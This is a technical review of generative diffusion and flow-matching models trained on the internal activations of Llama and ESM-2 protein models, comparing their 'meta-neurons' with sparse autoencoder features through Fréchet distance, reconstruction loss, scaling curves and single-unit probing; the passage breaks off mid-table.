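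The running vector is twice as wide as the activation, and each block's hidden layer is twice as wide as the running vector. For Llama 1B, the running vector has 4,096 entries and each block has 8,192 hidden units. Narrower networks generated poor activations, plausibly because the network has to output the noise as well as the activation. The noise fills every dimension, so a narrow network would have little capacity left for estimating the activation.

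Luo and colleagues built four versions of the diffusion model for Llama 1B, with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks and between 0.5 and 3.3 billion weights. The version for Llama 8B has 6 blocks and 3.4 billion weights. The largest version for Llama 1B is about three times the size of Llama 1B itself, although it models the activations of only one of the 16 layers. An SAE for the same layer has about 0.1 billion weights.

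### Data and cost

The training text is a one-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages also used to train language models. Luo and colleagues run the host on up to 2,048 tokens of each document and record the residual stream at the middle layer for every token except the start-of-sequence marker. Training uses each activation once, in batches of 4,096.

A billion Llama 1B activations would take about four terabytes to store at two bytes per number. To avoid storing them all, one process runs the host and fills a fixed-size buffer with activations, while another trains GLP on them and then discards them. Each GLP was trained on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the longest run took 5.6 days. This is much less computation than training a language model requires. The method requires recording the host's activations, so it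 can't be used on models that are available only through a company's interface.

Hinjos and Urcelay use the same design for protein models, with 3 to 24 blocks and the same width ratios. Their activation vectors are shorter and their datasets smaller, between 100 and 500 million activations from five million proteins, so they save the activations to disk. They also remove every test protein from the training data. About 98% of the test proteins appear in UniRef50, the database they sampled for training, so without this step the model could have been trained on some of the activations used to evaluate it.

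### Meta-neurons

A meta-neuron is one hidden unit in one of GLP's blocks. Apart from the adjustment for $t$, its value is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^{1}\cdot x)\,(w_i^{2}\cdot x)$$

where $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_1$ and $W_2$. This is the product that a block computes just before $W_3$ maps it back to the running vector. To read the meta-neurons for an activation, researchers add noise to it at a chosen level, such as $t = 0.1$, and run the network once. They add the noise because GLP has seen mostly noisy inputs in training. The 24-block model for Llama 1B has 196,608 meta-neurons, twelve times the number of features in the SAE to which Luo and colleagues compare it. The model for Llama 8B has 98,304, three quarters of the number in its SAE.

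Meta-neurons differ from SAE features in three ways that affect their use. The loss doesn't push meta-neurons towards zero, so many may be active at once. Their values also depend on $t$ and, to some extent, on the particular noise sampled. Each SAE feature has a direction that researchers can use for steering, but a meta-neuron in a late block has no single such direction, because it depends on the activation through several nonlinear layers.

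### One model for all layers, and stated limits

Training a separate GLP for each layer would take a lot of compute, so Luo and colleagues also trained one model on activations from all 16 layers of Llama 1B. The network also receives the layer's position, encoded as a vector and added to the encoding of $t$. At the middle layer, this model's samples match real activations slightly less closely than samples from a model trained on that layer alone. The model still handles one activation at a time, so it learns what is typical at each layer but not which activation at layer 9 would normally follow a given activation at layer 8.

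Luo and colleagues name three limits of their approach: GLP treats tokens independently, most of their work concerns the residual stream at a single layer, and GLP is unconditional, meaning it receives no label or other information about the activation it should produce. To correct an edited activation with GLP, researchers must first add noise to it, which destroys some information. In the one-number example, adding noise to an activation of +1 up to $t = 0.5$ and then removing it in many small steps would give −1 about 16% of the time. Such errors should be rarer for a feature that is spread over many entries, since the noise in different entries partly cancels out. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the network the clean activation as an extra input, which could reduce the loss of information.

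### Earlier generative models of activations

Researchers modelled the activations of image networks in this way well before GLP, often to produce pictures. Anh Nguyen and colleagues' Plug and Play Generative Networks (2017) used a network trained to remove noise from the internal features of an image classifier. The difference between such a network's output and its input points towards more typical features. The method combined this with a push towards a chosen class, such as "volcano", and a generator that turned the features into an image. The denoising network served much the same purpose as GLP does in steering, which is to keep the features realistic while something else pushes them towards a goal.

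In 2020, Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer introduced the invertible interpretation network, a normalising flow for interpreting hidden representations. It translates a representation into independent Gaussian factors, each meant to hold one concept. The flow learns which factor to use for a concept from pairs of images that share it. These pairs supply information that a density alone lacks, as the previous section explained.

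Tianhong Li, Dina Katabi and Kaiming He brought diffusion to activations in 2024. They trained a diffusion model on the representations of a self-supervised image network, which learns from pictures without labels, and used each generated representation to guide an image generator. Luo and colleagues credit them with observing that the denoiser has to be wide. Shi et al. (2026), in *Latent Diffusion Model Without Variational Autoencoder*, train diffusion directly on the features of DINO, another self-supervised network, and add a small branch for the fine visual detail that those features leave out. Both projects generate activations in order to produce images. Luo and colleagues use generated activations mainly to check their model, and are interested in the trained network itself.

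### Other models from 2025 and 2026

*RLFR* (2025), which appeared four months before GLP, also trained a flow-matching model on a language model's activations, using hidden states from reasoning. If the flow model predicts the velocity poorly for a new state, that state is probably unlike the ones it was trained on. *RLFR* uses this prediction error as a signal in reinforcement learning, whereas Luo and colleagues mention a similar measure of unusual activations only as future work.

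*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds text conditioning, which GLP lacks. Its flow model, a transformer, receives a noisy activation, the layer, the token's position and a description such as "Be concise and harmless". A separate frozen network turns the description into vectors, which the transformer takes in through attention. To edit an activation, UniSteer runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired one. It adds no random noise, so it avoids the information loss caused by GLP's correction.

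The description also lets the researcher specify what they want, which an unconditional prior does not allow. However, every training example needs a description. Shi and colleagues used about 270,000 examples, from collections about personas, helpfulness, specific concepts and formatting rules, and took activations only from the responses. Each example can supply many activations, but the text covers a much narrower range than FineWeb. UniSteer may therefore model normal activations less reliably on other kinds of text.

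Some models use the mathematics of flows without learning a prior. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that starts from a real activation instead of noise and moves it in three steps to a steered one, guided by a description of a concept. Training rewards the flow for making a desired response from the host model more probable, and the loss never compares the steered activation with real ones. The flow can therefore steer well, but it does not estimate how typical an activation is.

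*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) also starts from real activations, but it does learn a target distribution. Its flow moves activations produced during wordy reasoning into the distribution of those produced during concise reasoning. The paper describes two obstacles. First, a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and can dominate the vector's length. Second, the learned velocity is close to zero in some regions between the two distributions, so an activation may get stuck there. Extreme values often occur at the start of a text, which may be why Luo and colleagues leave out the opening marker.

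In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) model how activations depend on earlier text. Their flow model takes a summary of the host's activations on a prompt and samples possible values for the average activation over the answer, before the host generates any of it. They trained it on 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each, using Qwen3.5-9B as the host. The flow model has 353 million weights, about a tenth as many as the largest GLPs.

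They also compared the flow with a much simpler model, a Gaussian centred on the prediction of an ordinary feedforward network. They scored each by how well its predicted distribution matched the sampled answers, with lower scores better. The Gaussian was slightly better on new prompts from the same source as the training data (0.0669 against 0.0675), and the flow was slightly better on two other sets of prompts (0.0685 against 0.0698, and 0.1003 against 0.1033). An average over a whole answer probably has a simpler distribution than the activation at a single token, so a Gaussian may do worse on the single-token activations that GLP is trained to model.

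## Evidence from generated and reconstructed activations

Nobody can spot flaws in a list of 4,096 numbers by eye, as people usually can in a generated picture, so Luo and colleagues check GLP with statistics. They compare generated activations with real ones, and they measure how much worse the host predicts text when they put denoised activations back into it.

### Fréchet distance

Their main statistic is the Fréchet distance, a common score for image generators. For two arbitrary distributions it is hard to compute, but for two Gaussians there is a formula, as *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) explains. Researchers therefore calculate the mean and covariance of each set of vectors and treat both sets as Gaussian:

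$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real activations, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each activation were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and the value is 0 only when the real and generated activations have the same mean and covariance.

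Luo and colleagues compare 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, taking one token per document. Even two sets of real activations have a distance above 0, because the covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries for Llama 1B and more than eight million for Llama 8B, so estimates from 50,000 samples always differ a little. This distance serves as a floor. The raw distance also depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be used to compare hosts. Hinjos and Urcelay divide it by the floor for their protein models, and the table gives the same ratio for the Llama models.

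| Host | Activations compared with real ones | Fréchet distance | Ratio to floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Other real activations | 0.22 | 1 |
| | SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| | GLP, 3 blocks | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| | GLP, 24 blocks | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Llama 8B | Other real activations | 2.60 | 1 |
| | SAE reconstructions | 6.91 | 2.7 |
| | GLP, 6 blocks | 5.93 | 2.3 |
| ESM-2, 320 dimensions | GLP, 24 blocks, 500 million activations | 2.58 | 2.42 |
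| ESM-2, 1,280 dimensions | GLP, 24 blocks, 100 million activations | 1,227 | 3.86 |

The best models for three different hosts all score about 2.3 to 2.4 times the floor. The GLP for the larger protein model does worse, but it was trained on 100 million activations, a fifth as many as the best GLP for the smaller one. With the same amount of data, the smaller model's GLP reaches only 4.06. The single GLP for all 16 layers of Llama 1B scores 0.66 at the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for one trained on that layer alone.

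GLP scores much better than the SAE on Llama 1B but only slightly better on Llama 8B. Luo and colleagues think the comparison favours the SAE, because the SAE starts from real activations while GLP starts from pure noise. But the Fréchet distance also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because it penalises missing variance. A reconstruction usually varies less than the original, since it leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to explain. An SAE is not a generator, so its score does not show how well a generator built on a sparse dictionary would do.

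Luo and colleagues also plot real and generated activations for Llama 8B on the first two principal components. With very few sampling steps, the generated points cover only part of the region occupied by the real ones. From about 20 steps on, the two sets look much the same. Hinjos and Urcelay see a similar pattern, with generated points collapsed together at one step and matching the real ones well at 1,000. They warn that at low step counts the Fréchet distance mostly measures the sampler's error, so they always report it at 1,000 steps.

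Such a plot can reveal clusters or curves that a mean and covariance would miss, but it shows only two of 4,096 dimensions. It is also a weak test, because the SAE's reconstructions are about as hard to tell from real activations in this kind of plot as GLP's samples are, even though the reconstructions raise the host's loss much more.

### What a single Gaussian would score

The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. The Gaussian fitted to the seven weekdays has the same mean and covariance as the weekdays, so its Fréchet distance from them is exactly 0, even though about 22% of its samples land near the empty centre of the circle.

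The same applies to Llama 1B. Samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and full covariance as its activations would score about 0.22, much better than the largest GLP's 0.53 (lower is better). Drawing them requires no neural network. The score therefore cannot show that GLP has learned anything beyond what PCA already assumes. It can only reveal failures, and GLP's score is above the floor, which shows that even its means and covariances are slightly off.

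This weakness is well known. *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (2021), which applies the score to a language model's sentence representations, states the Gaussian assumption. *AdvFD* (2026) lists the Gaussian approximation and finite-sample error among the score's limits for images. The weakness is somewhat less serious for images because researchers compute the score on features from an image classifier, where it tends to agree with how good the pictures look, but no comparable check exists for activations.

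In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 responds differently to real activations and to random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. They moved a real activation from an early layer towards a target in 100 small steps and recorded how far the final layer's activation shifted. The final layer typically changes little at first and then abruptly. The steepest change came at step 41 on average when the target was another real activation, and at step 52 when it was a draw from the Gaussian.

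The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures this difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the Gaussian targets it was 0.45, so GPT-2 responds to some property of real activations that the Fréchet distance cannot detect.

In the same experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues also tested sparse dictionaries as generators. They built artificial activations by replacing each active SAE feature with another that is active about as often, which lowered the statistic to 0.28. When they also chose features whose angles to the strongest feature matched those in a real activation, the statistic fell to 0.11. So the features in an activation are not drawn independently from the dictionary, contrary to what sparse coding assumes.

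Even the best artificial activations failed a second test. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on GPT-2's final layer, but the layer was more sensitive to changes in the artificial ones. Running both tests on GLP samples would show whether a host model responds to them as it does to real activations. The published results come from one small model, at an early layer and on ten-token prompts, so the size of the effect may differ in Llama.

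### Tests that could show more

A classifier two-sample test would address the blind spot by training a classifier to tell generated activations from real ones and testing it on new examples. An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier cannot separate the two. Running the test on GLP samples and on samples from a matched Gaussian would show how much GLP gains from its flexibility.

Another option is held-out likelihood, the probability density a model assigns to real activations excluded from its training data. For a flow-matching model, one can calculate this density by following an activation along its path to noise and tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. This is slow in thousands of dimensions, but the result can be compared with the likelihood under a Gaussian.

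The test that requires the least computation compares GLP's loss with that of an ideal denoiser for a single Gaussian. The formula in the previous section uses only the variance along each principal component, so the Gaussian denoiser requires no training.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Hinjos and Urcelay report any of these tests for their GLPs. The closest result for a language model comes from He and Jiralerspong, who found that a flow and a Gaussian performed almost equally well, but their models predict averages over whole answers.

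*Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies the likelihood test to brain recordings and finds that normalising flows assign higher likelihood to the data than mixtures of Gaussians do. The mixtures did about as well as the flows in the dense regions of the distribution but worse at its sharp corners. If network activations are similar, a flexible model would help mostly with the less common ones, which contribute little to a mean or covariance.

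### Putting reconstructions back into the host

Another way to judge an artificial activation is to measure its effect on the host model's predictions. SAE researchers replace each activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the host's next-token loss rises, which is called the delta LM loss. Unlike the Fréchet distance, it depends on whether the reconstruction keeps the information needed to predict that particular text.

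GLP does not compress activations, so Luo and colleagues adapt the test. They mix each standardised activation with an equal amount of noise ($t = 0.5$), then use GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps, which requires it to infer what the noise obscured. They do this for every token except special markers, in 2,048 passages of up to 128 tokens each. Neither GLP nor the SAE was trained on these passages.

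On Llama 8B, the loss rises by 0.051 with GLP and by 0.198 with the SAE. This means that Llama assigns about 5% less probability to the correct next token with GLP, and about 18% less with the SAE (as geometric averages). GLP also does better on the version of Llama 8B that Meta tuned to follow instructions, with increases of 0.086 and 0.222, although Luo and colleagues trained it only on the original version. However, the increase grows somewhat more for GLP (by 0.035) than for the SAE (by 0.025) on the tuned model, perhaps because GLP pulls activations towards what was typical of the original model.

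### How much information each method receives

The fairness of the comparison depends on how much information each method receives about the original activation. With enough information, any competent method could reconstruct the activation almost exactly.

For GLP, the limit comes from the noise. At $t = 0.5$, signal and noise have the same variance in each standardised entry. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives at most

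$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

per dimension, or 2,048 bits for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 8B.

For an SAE, the limit comes from the small number of active features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its cost per activation becomes negligible when there are many activations. For each activation, the sender also has to specify which features are active and how large each amount is, which takes at most about

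$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $D$ the size of the dictionary and $B$ the number of bits per amount. They use $B = 7$. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, this comes to about 1,400 bits, while sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376.

The SAE for Llama 8B has 131,072 features, or $2^{17}$, and keeps about 50 of them, so its budget is $50 \times (7+17) = 1{,}200$ bits. This is somewhat too high because the order of the features does not matter. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts only the possible sets of features, which here reduces the number of bits needed to name them from 850 to about 636 and the total to about 986.

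GLP may thus have received about twice as much information as the SAE, but both figures are upper limits, and the true amount for GLP could be much lower. The noisy activation carries the full 2,048 bits only if activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found an effective rank of around 90% of the full dimension at the same layer of Llama 8B. Equal variance would give 100%, so unequal variances alone probably do not reduce the amount of information drastically. Other structure in the activations could reduce it further. For example, if the host produced only the seven weekday activations, no measurement could convey more than $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

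A fairer test would vary both limits and plot the damage against the number of bits, much as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) plots reconstruction error against the number of active features. By the formulas above, GLP's ceiling would match the SAE's at a noise level of about 0.59 to 0.61 instead of 0.5. Giving the same noisy activations to an ideal Gaussian denoiser would also help. If it did nearly as well as GLP, most of GLP's advantage over the SAE would come from its more informative input.

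Even if the SAE's 50 features and a noisy activation carried the same number of bits, they would serve different purposes. The features are meant to give a person a readable explanation, which the noisy activation does not provide, and the SAE's designers accept worse reconstructions for that purpose.

Luo and colleagues suggest that GLP also leads because SAE reconstructions are further off-distribution. GLP's output differs from the original activation but should still look like something the host would produce. Giglemiani and colleagues describe mixed earlier evidence on SAE errors. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE errors were not unusually harmful compared with alternatives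 more realistic than random vectors.

The squared distance between reconstruction and original would help to settle this, but Luo and colleagues do not report it. GLP produces one plausible activation instead of the average of all plausible ones, which doubles the expected squared error for an ideal model. If GLP's reconstructions were further from the originals than the SAE's and still did less harm, that would be good evidence for Luo and colleagues' explanation.

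### How the loss falls with compute

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of four sizes on Llama 1B and fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\, C^{-0.169}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which they estimate as six per weight per activation. The largest model has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on a billion activations, so $C$ is about $2\times10^{19}$ and the curve gives a loss of 0.76. The constant 0.52 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute.

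Only the second term shrinks with compute. It halves when $C$ grows by a factor of $2^{1/0.169}$, or about 60. The largest model's loss is 0.24 above the estimated floor of 0.52, and reducing this gap to 0.12 would take about $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations. If the largest model was also the one that took 5.6 days to train, the same graphics processor would need about eleven months. A well-funded group could afford that, and Luo and colleagues find that steering and probing scores improve as the loss falls. But the floor is an extrapolation, and a different value would change how much further the loss could fall.

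The loss of 0.76 can also be roughly compared with that of a single Gaussian. In the previous section, an ideal Gaussian denoiser had a loss of 1.57 with equal variances and 0.94 when a tenth of the components held 90% of the variance. If variance in Llama 1B is spread as evenly as the effective rank suggests for Llama 8B, the Gaussian's loss should be well above 0.76. GLP would then have learned a good deal beyond means and covariances, which the Fréchet distance could not show. This evidence is indirect because the effective rank comes from a different model and GLP's rescaling changes the variances. A few components with very large variance could also lower the Gaussian's loss considerably. Calculating the Gaussian's loss from Llama 1B's own activations would remove the doubt.

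The protein models seem to improve more slowly. Hinjos and Urcelay trained eight GLPs on the smaller host, with four depths and two amounts of data, and the losses followed a single curve with an exponent of about 0.056. If that exponent held, halving the part of the loss that compute can remove would require about 240,000 times as much compute. They advise against treating the curve as a law because their runs span little more than one order of magnitude, which is too short a range to estimate the loss floor.

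The missing loss floor could account for the whole difference. Between the smallest and largest protein runs, the loss fell from 1.017 to 0.835 while compute rose 36-fold. With a floor of zero, these two points give an exponent of 0.055, almost exactly the published value, but a floor of 0.62 gives 0.17, the same as for Llama 1B. The data therefore do not show that protein activations are harder to learn.

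A lower loss does not guarantee better samples. On the smaller protein host, the 24-block model trained on 100 million activations reached a loss of 0.924 and a Fréchet distance of 3.88. A 3-block model trained on 500 million activations used less compute and had a higher loss, 0.946, but a lower Fréchet distance, 3.54. In this comparison, more data improved the match in means and covariances, which the Fréchet distance measures, more than a deeper network did.

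## Evidence from probing single units

If a meta-neuron represents a concept, its value alone should show whether the concept is present. Luo and colleagues test this on the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, and compare meta-neurons with SAE features and with the host's own units.

### The one-unit probe

Suppose the task is again to tell basketball players from other athletes by name. The procedure has four steps:

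1. Compute the value of every unit for each name.
2. For each unit, find the difference between its average value on basketball players and on everyone else. Keep the 512 units with the largest differences.
3. For each of the 512, fit a logistic regression that predicts the answer from that unit's value alone.
4. Choose the unit with the highest AUC on a validation set, and report its AUC on a separate test set.

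The unit that scores best out of 512 on any one set of names will do so partly by luck. The test names were not used to choose the unit, so its score on them is a fair measure.

Luo and colleagues compare four kinds of unit: SAE features, the entries of the layer's output (the activation itself), the layer's feedforward neurons, and meta-neurons. The table gives AUCs averaged over the 113 tasks for the best single unit and for a probe that uses all the units.

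| Host | Units | Number of units | Best single unit | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SAE features | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| | Entries of the layer's output | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| | Host's neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| | Meta-neurons | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | SAE features | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| | Entries of the layer's output | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| | Host's neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
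| | Meta-neurons | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Meta-neurons score highest among single units on both host models. Those for Llama 1B score slightly higher than the neurons of Llama 8B, although the confidence intervals overlap. SAE features score lowest, even though SAEs are meant to give each concept its own feature.

With all units together, GLP only ties with the raw activation. Its only input is the activation plus some noise, so its units cannot contain information about the text that the activation lacks. But GLP can concentrate that information in individual units. On Llama 8B, going from all units to the best single one lowers AUC by 0.07 for GLP, compared with 0.12 for the host's neurons, 0.14 for the SAE and 0.17 for the raw activation.

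Concentration matters more for discovering what an activation represents by looking at units one at a time than for building a classifier from labels, where it is of little use because an ordinary probe on the raw activation scores 0.94. The one-unit probe only partly tests its value for discovery, because it uses labels to find the right unit among 98,304. Luo and colleagues look at examples for units that the probes had already picked out, and do not report what share of all meta-neurons a person could interpret.

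### Why SAE features score low

The scoring rule puts sparse features at a disadvantage. Any one SAE feature is zero on most texts, and AUC counts a tie as half a success. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones, its score is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}$$

A feature that is active for half of all basketball players and for nobody else therefore scores only 0.75, although a person reading the features might find it satisfactory.

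Using another measure, such as F1, could change the order. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that are flagged. If 1% of examples were positive, the half-of-all-players feature would have an F1 of 0.67, while a unit with an AUC of 0.87 whose values followed two overlapping bell curves would reach about 0.2 at best. AUC is the right measure if the unit is meant to rank every example, and F1 if it is meant to flag the positive ones.

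A larger dictionary would probably not help the SAE much. Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features on Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that size made little difference to their probes. SAEs that kept more features active did better, which would be expected if ties are part of the problem. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

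Their main result concerns probes on many SAE features. They hoped that features matching human concepts would help a probe when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. To test this, they chose among five standard methods on each task by validation score, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an added option. With plentiful data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't improve the average score under the harder conditions either.

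### Noise level and candidate units

For the comparison above, Luo and colleagues read the meta-neurons at a low noise level, $t = 0.1$. To study how probing scores change with training compute, they prefer $t = 0.5$ because the trend is cleaner there. They suggest that a noisier input separates good GLPs from poor ones because the network has to do more work to recover the concept. At $t = 0.5$, the scores were still rising at the largest compute budget they tried. They appear to choose the candidate units at the end of training and then track the same units through earlier checkpoints. This would exaggerate the improvement within a single run, but not the differences between models of different sizes.

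The methods also differ greatly in how many units they can choose from. Luo and colleagues see no noticeable relationship between this number and the scores, since GLP has more units than the SAE on Llama 1B and fewer on Llama 8B, yet scores higher on both. They also tested every unit to check that the shortlist of 512 does no harm, but only for the host's neurons and the layer's output. On Llama 8B, the shortlist covers an eighth of the output's entries but only about 0.4% of the SAE features and 0.5% of the meta-neurons, so they did not run the check on the methods where the shortlist is most likely to have left out a good unit.

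### What a winning unit responds to

A good score alone does not show that a unit represents the concept in the task's name, so Luo and colleagues also search a million tokens of web pages for the texts that most activate each of the highest-scoring meta-neurons. The best unit for "plays baseball" has an AUC of 0.99, and its top three examples are all about baseball. This unit is in the first of GLP's six blocks, where the activation has been through very little nonlinear processing. For most tasks, the best units are nearer the middle.

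The best unit for "contradiction" is much less convincing. The task is to tell whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, and the unit's AUC is 0.74. In its top examples, a writer disputes Henry Kissinger's lesson from the Vietnam War, a city known for polishing diamonds has other attractions, and someone who loves yellow dislikes yellow pollen. Luo and colleagues describe the pattern as expressions of disagreement, but only the first example involves any disagreement, while all three use the word "but" to mark a contrast. The unit may respond to words of contrast, which would be enough for a moderate score if such words are more common in contradictory pairs.

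Kantamneni and colleagues found clearer cases of this among SAE features. A feature for strings of numbers scored 0.78 at recognising headlines published while Barack Obama was president. A feature active mainly on punctuation scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's text from human text, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often end in a full stop and the human texts more often end in a space. These shortcuts are in the datasets, so they can raise the scores of meta-neurons too.

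Even a unit with the right meaning may respond to a narrower range of text than it appears to. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, where it was not active on the phrase at all. Luo and colleagues do not run such a test on meta-neurons, but it would be useful because a unit that responded to mentions of living rooms in any language would be closer to representing a concept than one that responded to two English words.

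A feature sometimes scores poorly because the labels are wrong. In a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature scored only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences labeled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from the label on a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and much more often than an ordinary probe on the activation. The single feature had less opportunity to fit the labeling errors because it was only one input.

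### Results on protein models

Hinjos and Urcelay repeat the comparison on two sizes of the protein model ESM-2. Their concepts come from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins, and apply to individual residues. For example, a probe predicts whether a residue lies in a zinc finger, a small fold that holds a zinc ion. They fixed the list of 110 concepts before running any probes. The negative examples come from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit that only tracks which protein a residue belongs to cannot separate them.

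They also test ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as charge and hydrophobicity (the tendency to repel water). For each property, they average each unit's activation over the protein and report the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely ranking proteins by this average matches ranking them by the property (1 is a perfect match).

| Best single unit | Concepts, small host (AUC) | Concepts, large host (AUC) | Properties, small host (correlation) | Properties, large host (correlation) |
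|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| SAE feature | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Host's neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Entry of the layer's output | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |

Meta-neurons have a small but consistent lead on the yes-or-no concepts. A meta-neuron beats the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts for the small host and on 105 for the large one. This concept-by-concept comparison is stronger evidence than two averages with overlapping confidence intervals, because some concepts are much harder than others for every method.

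With the larger host, GLP has no overall lead over the SAE on continuous properties, scoring higher on four, lower on five and the same on one. The host's size may not be the reason, since the GLP for the larger host was trained on only a fifth as much data.

The 110 concepts are also an uneven sample. Most of them (92) are domains or motifs, which are recognisable stretches of a protein with a known function or shape. Only four describe local structure, and single units do poorly on these. The best meta-neuron's AUC averages 0.752 across the four for the small host and 0.700 for the large one, and for "turn" it is about 0.60 on both.

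### Two falsification tests

Hinjos and Urcelay run two tests on the 104 and 105 concepts where a meta-neuron outperforms the best SAE feature. The tests examine whether meta-neurons do better because they carry new information or only because they concentrate information in single units.

The first test predicts the winning meta-neuron's value as a weighted sum of all 10,240 SAE features, with the weights fitted on some proteins and evaluated on others. The median $R^2$, the share of the meta-neuron's variance that the sum explains, is 0.76 for the small host and 0.73 for the large one.

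The remaining quarter may be unrelated to the concept. For SH2, a domain that binds to other proteins, only 17% of the small host's winning unit is linear in the SAE features, yet ten of those features together predict the concept as well as the unit does. A high $R^2$ is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The dictionary can rebuild most of the activation, so it should predict almost any unit that depends roughly linearly on the activation, including units that represent nothing in particular.

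The second, more direct test fits a joint probe on the 2, 5, 10 or 20 SAE features whose average values differ most between positive and negative residues, and records the smallest number of features that matches the meta-neuron's AUC.

| SAE features needed | Small host (104 concepts) | Large host (105 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| More than 20 | 10 | 4 |

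Twenty SAE features are therefore enough for 94 of the 104 concepts on the small host and 101 of the 105 on the large one. Most of the exceptions are near-misses, with a median shortfall of about 0.004 in AUC.

The one large exception seems to come from how the test picks its features. For proton acceptors, a type of active site, the joint probe on the small host scores about 0.63, which is 0.171 below the meta-neuron's 0.803. The best single SAE feature scores 0.715 on the same concept, so the twenty features must have been poorly chosen. A single entry of the raw activation scores 0.817, better than the meta-neuron.

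Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the advantage comes mostly from concentrating existing information in single units rather than adding new information. Their evidence supports this well for proteins. Luo and colleagues did not run the same tests on Llama, but GLP and the raw activation performed equally well when probes used all units, which suggests the same explanation.

### Would random units do as well?

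Concentration could come from what GLP has learned about activations, or just from having very many units to choose from. Testing a GLP with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper reports such a test.

A rough calculation shows why the number of units matters. Suppose that, along any direction, the positive and negative examples follow two Gaussian distributions of equal width whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian draw falls below $x$. For a random direction, $s$ is roughly a Gaussian draw centred on zero, so the best unit's $s$ tends to be more extreme when there are more units to choose from.

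Since nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream, we can treat the entries of Llama 1B's output as 2,048 random directions. The most extreme of 2,048 draws is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, and the most extreme of 196,608, the number of units in GLP, is about 4.7. With that many random directions, the best $s$ would be nearly 30% larger, which would raise the AUC from 0.77 to about 0.83, compared with 0.84 for GLP. The table shows the same estimate for the other hosts.

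| Host | Entries of the output | Best entry's AUC | Meta-neurons | Estimate for as many random directions | Best meta-neuron's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
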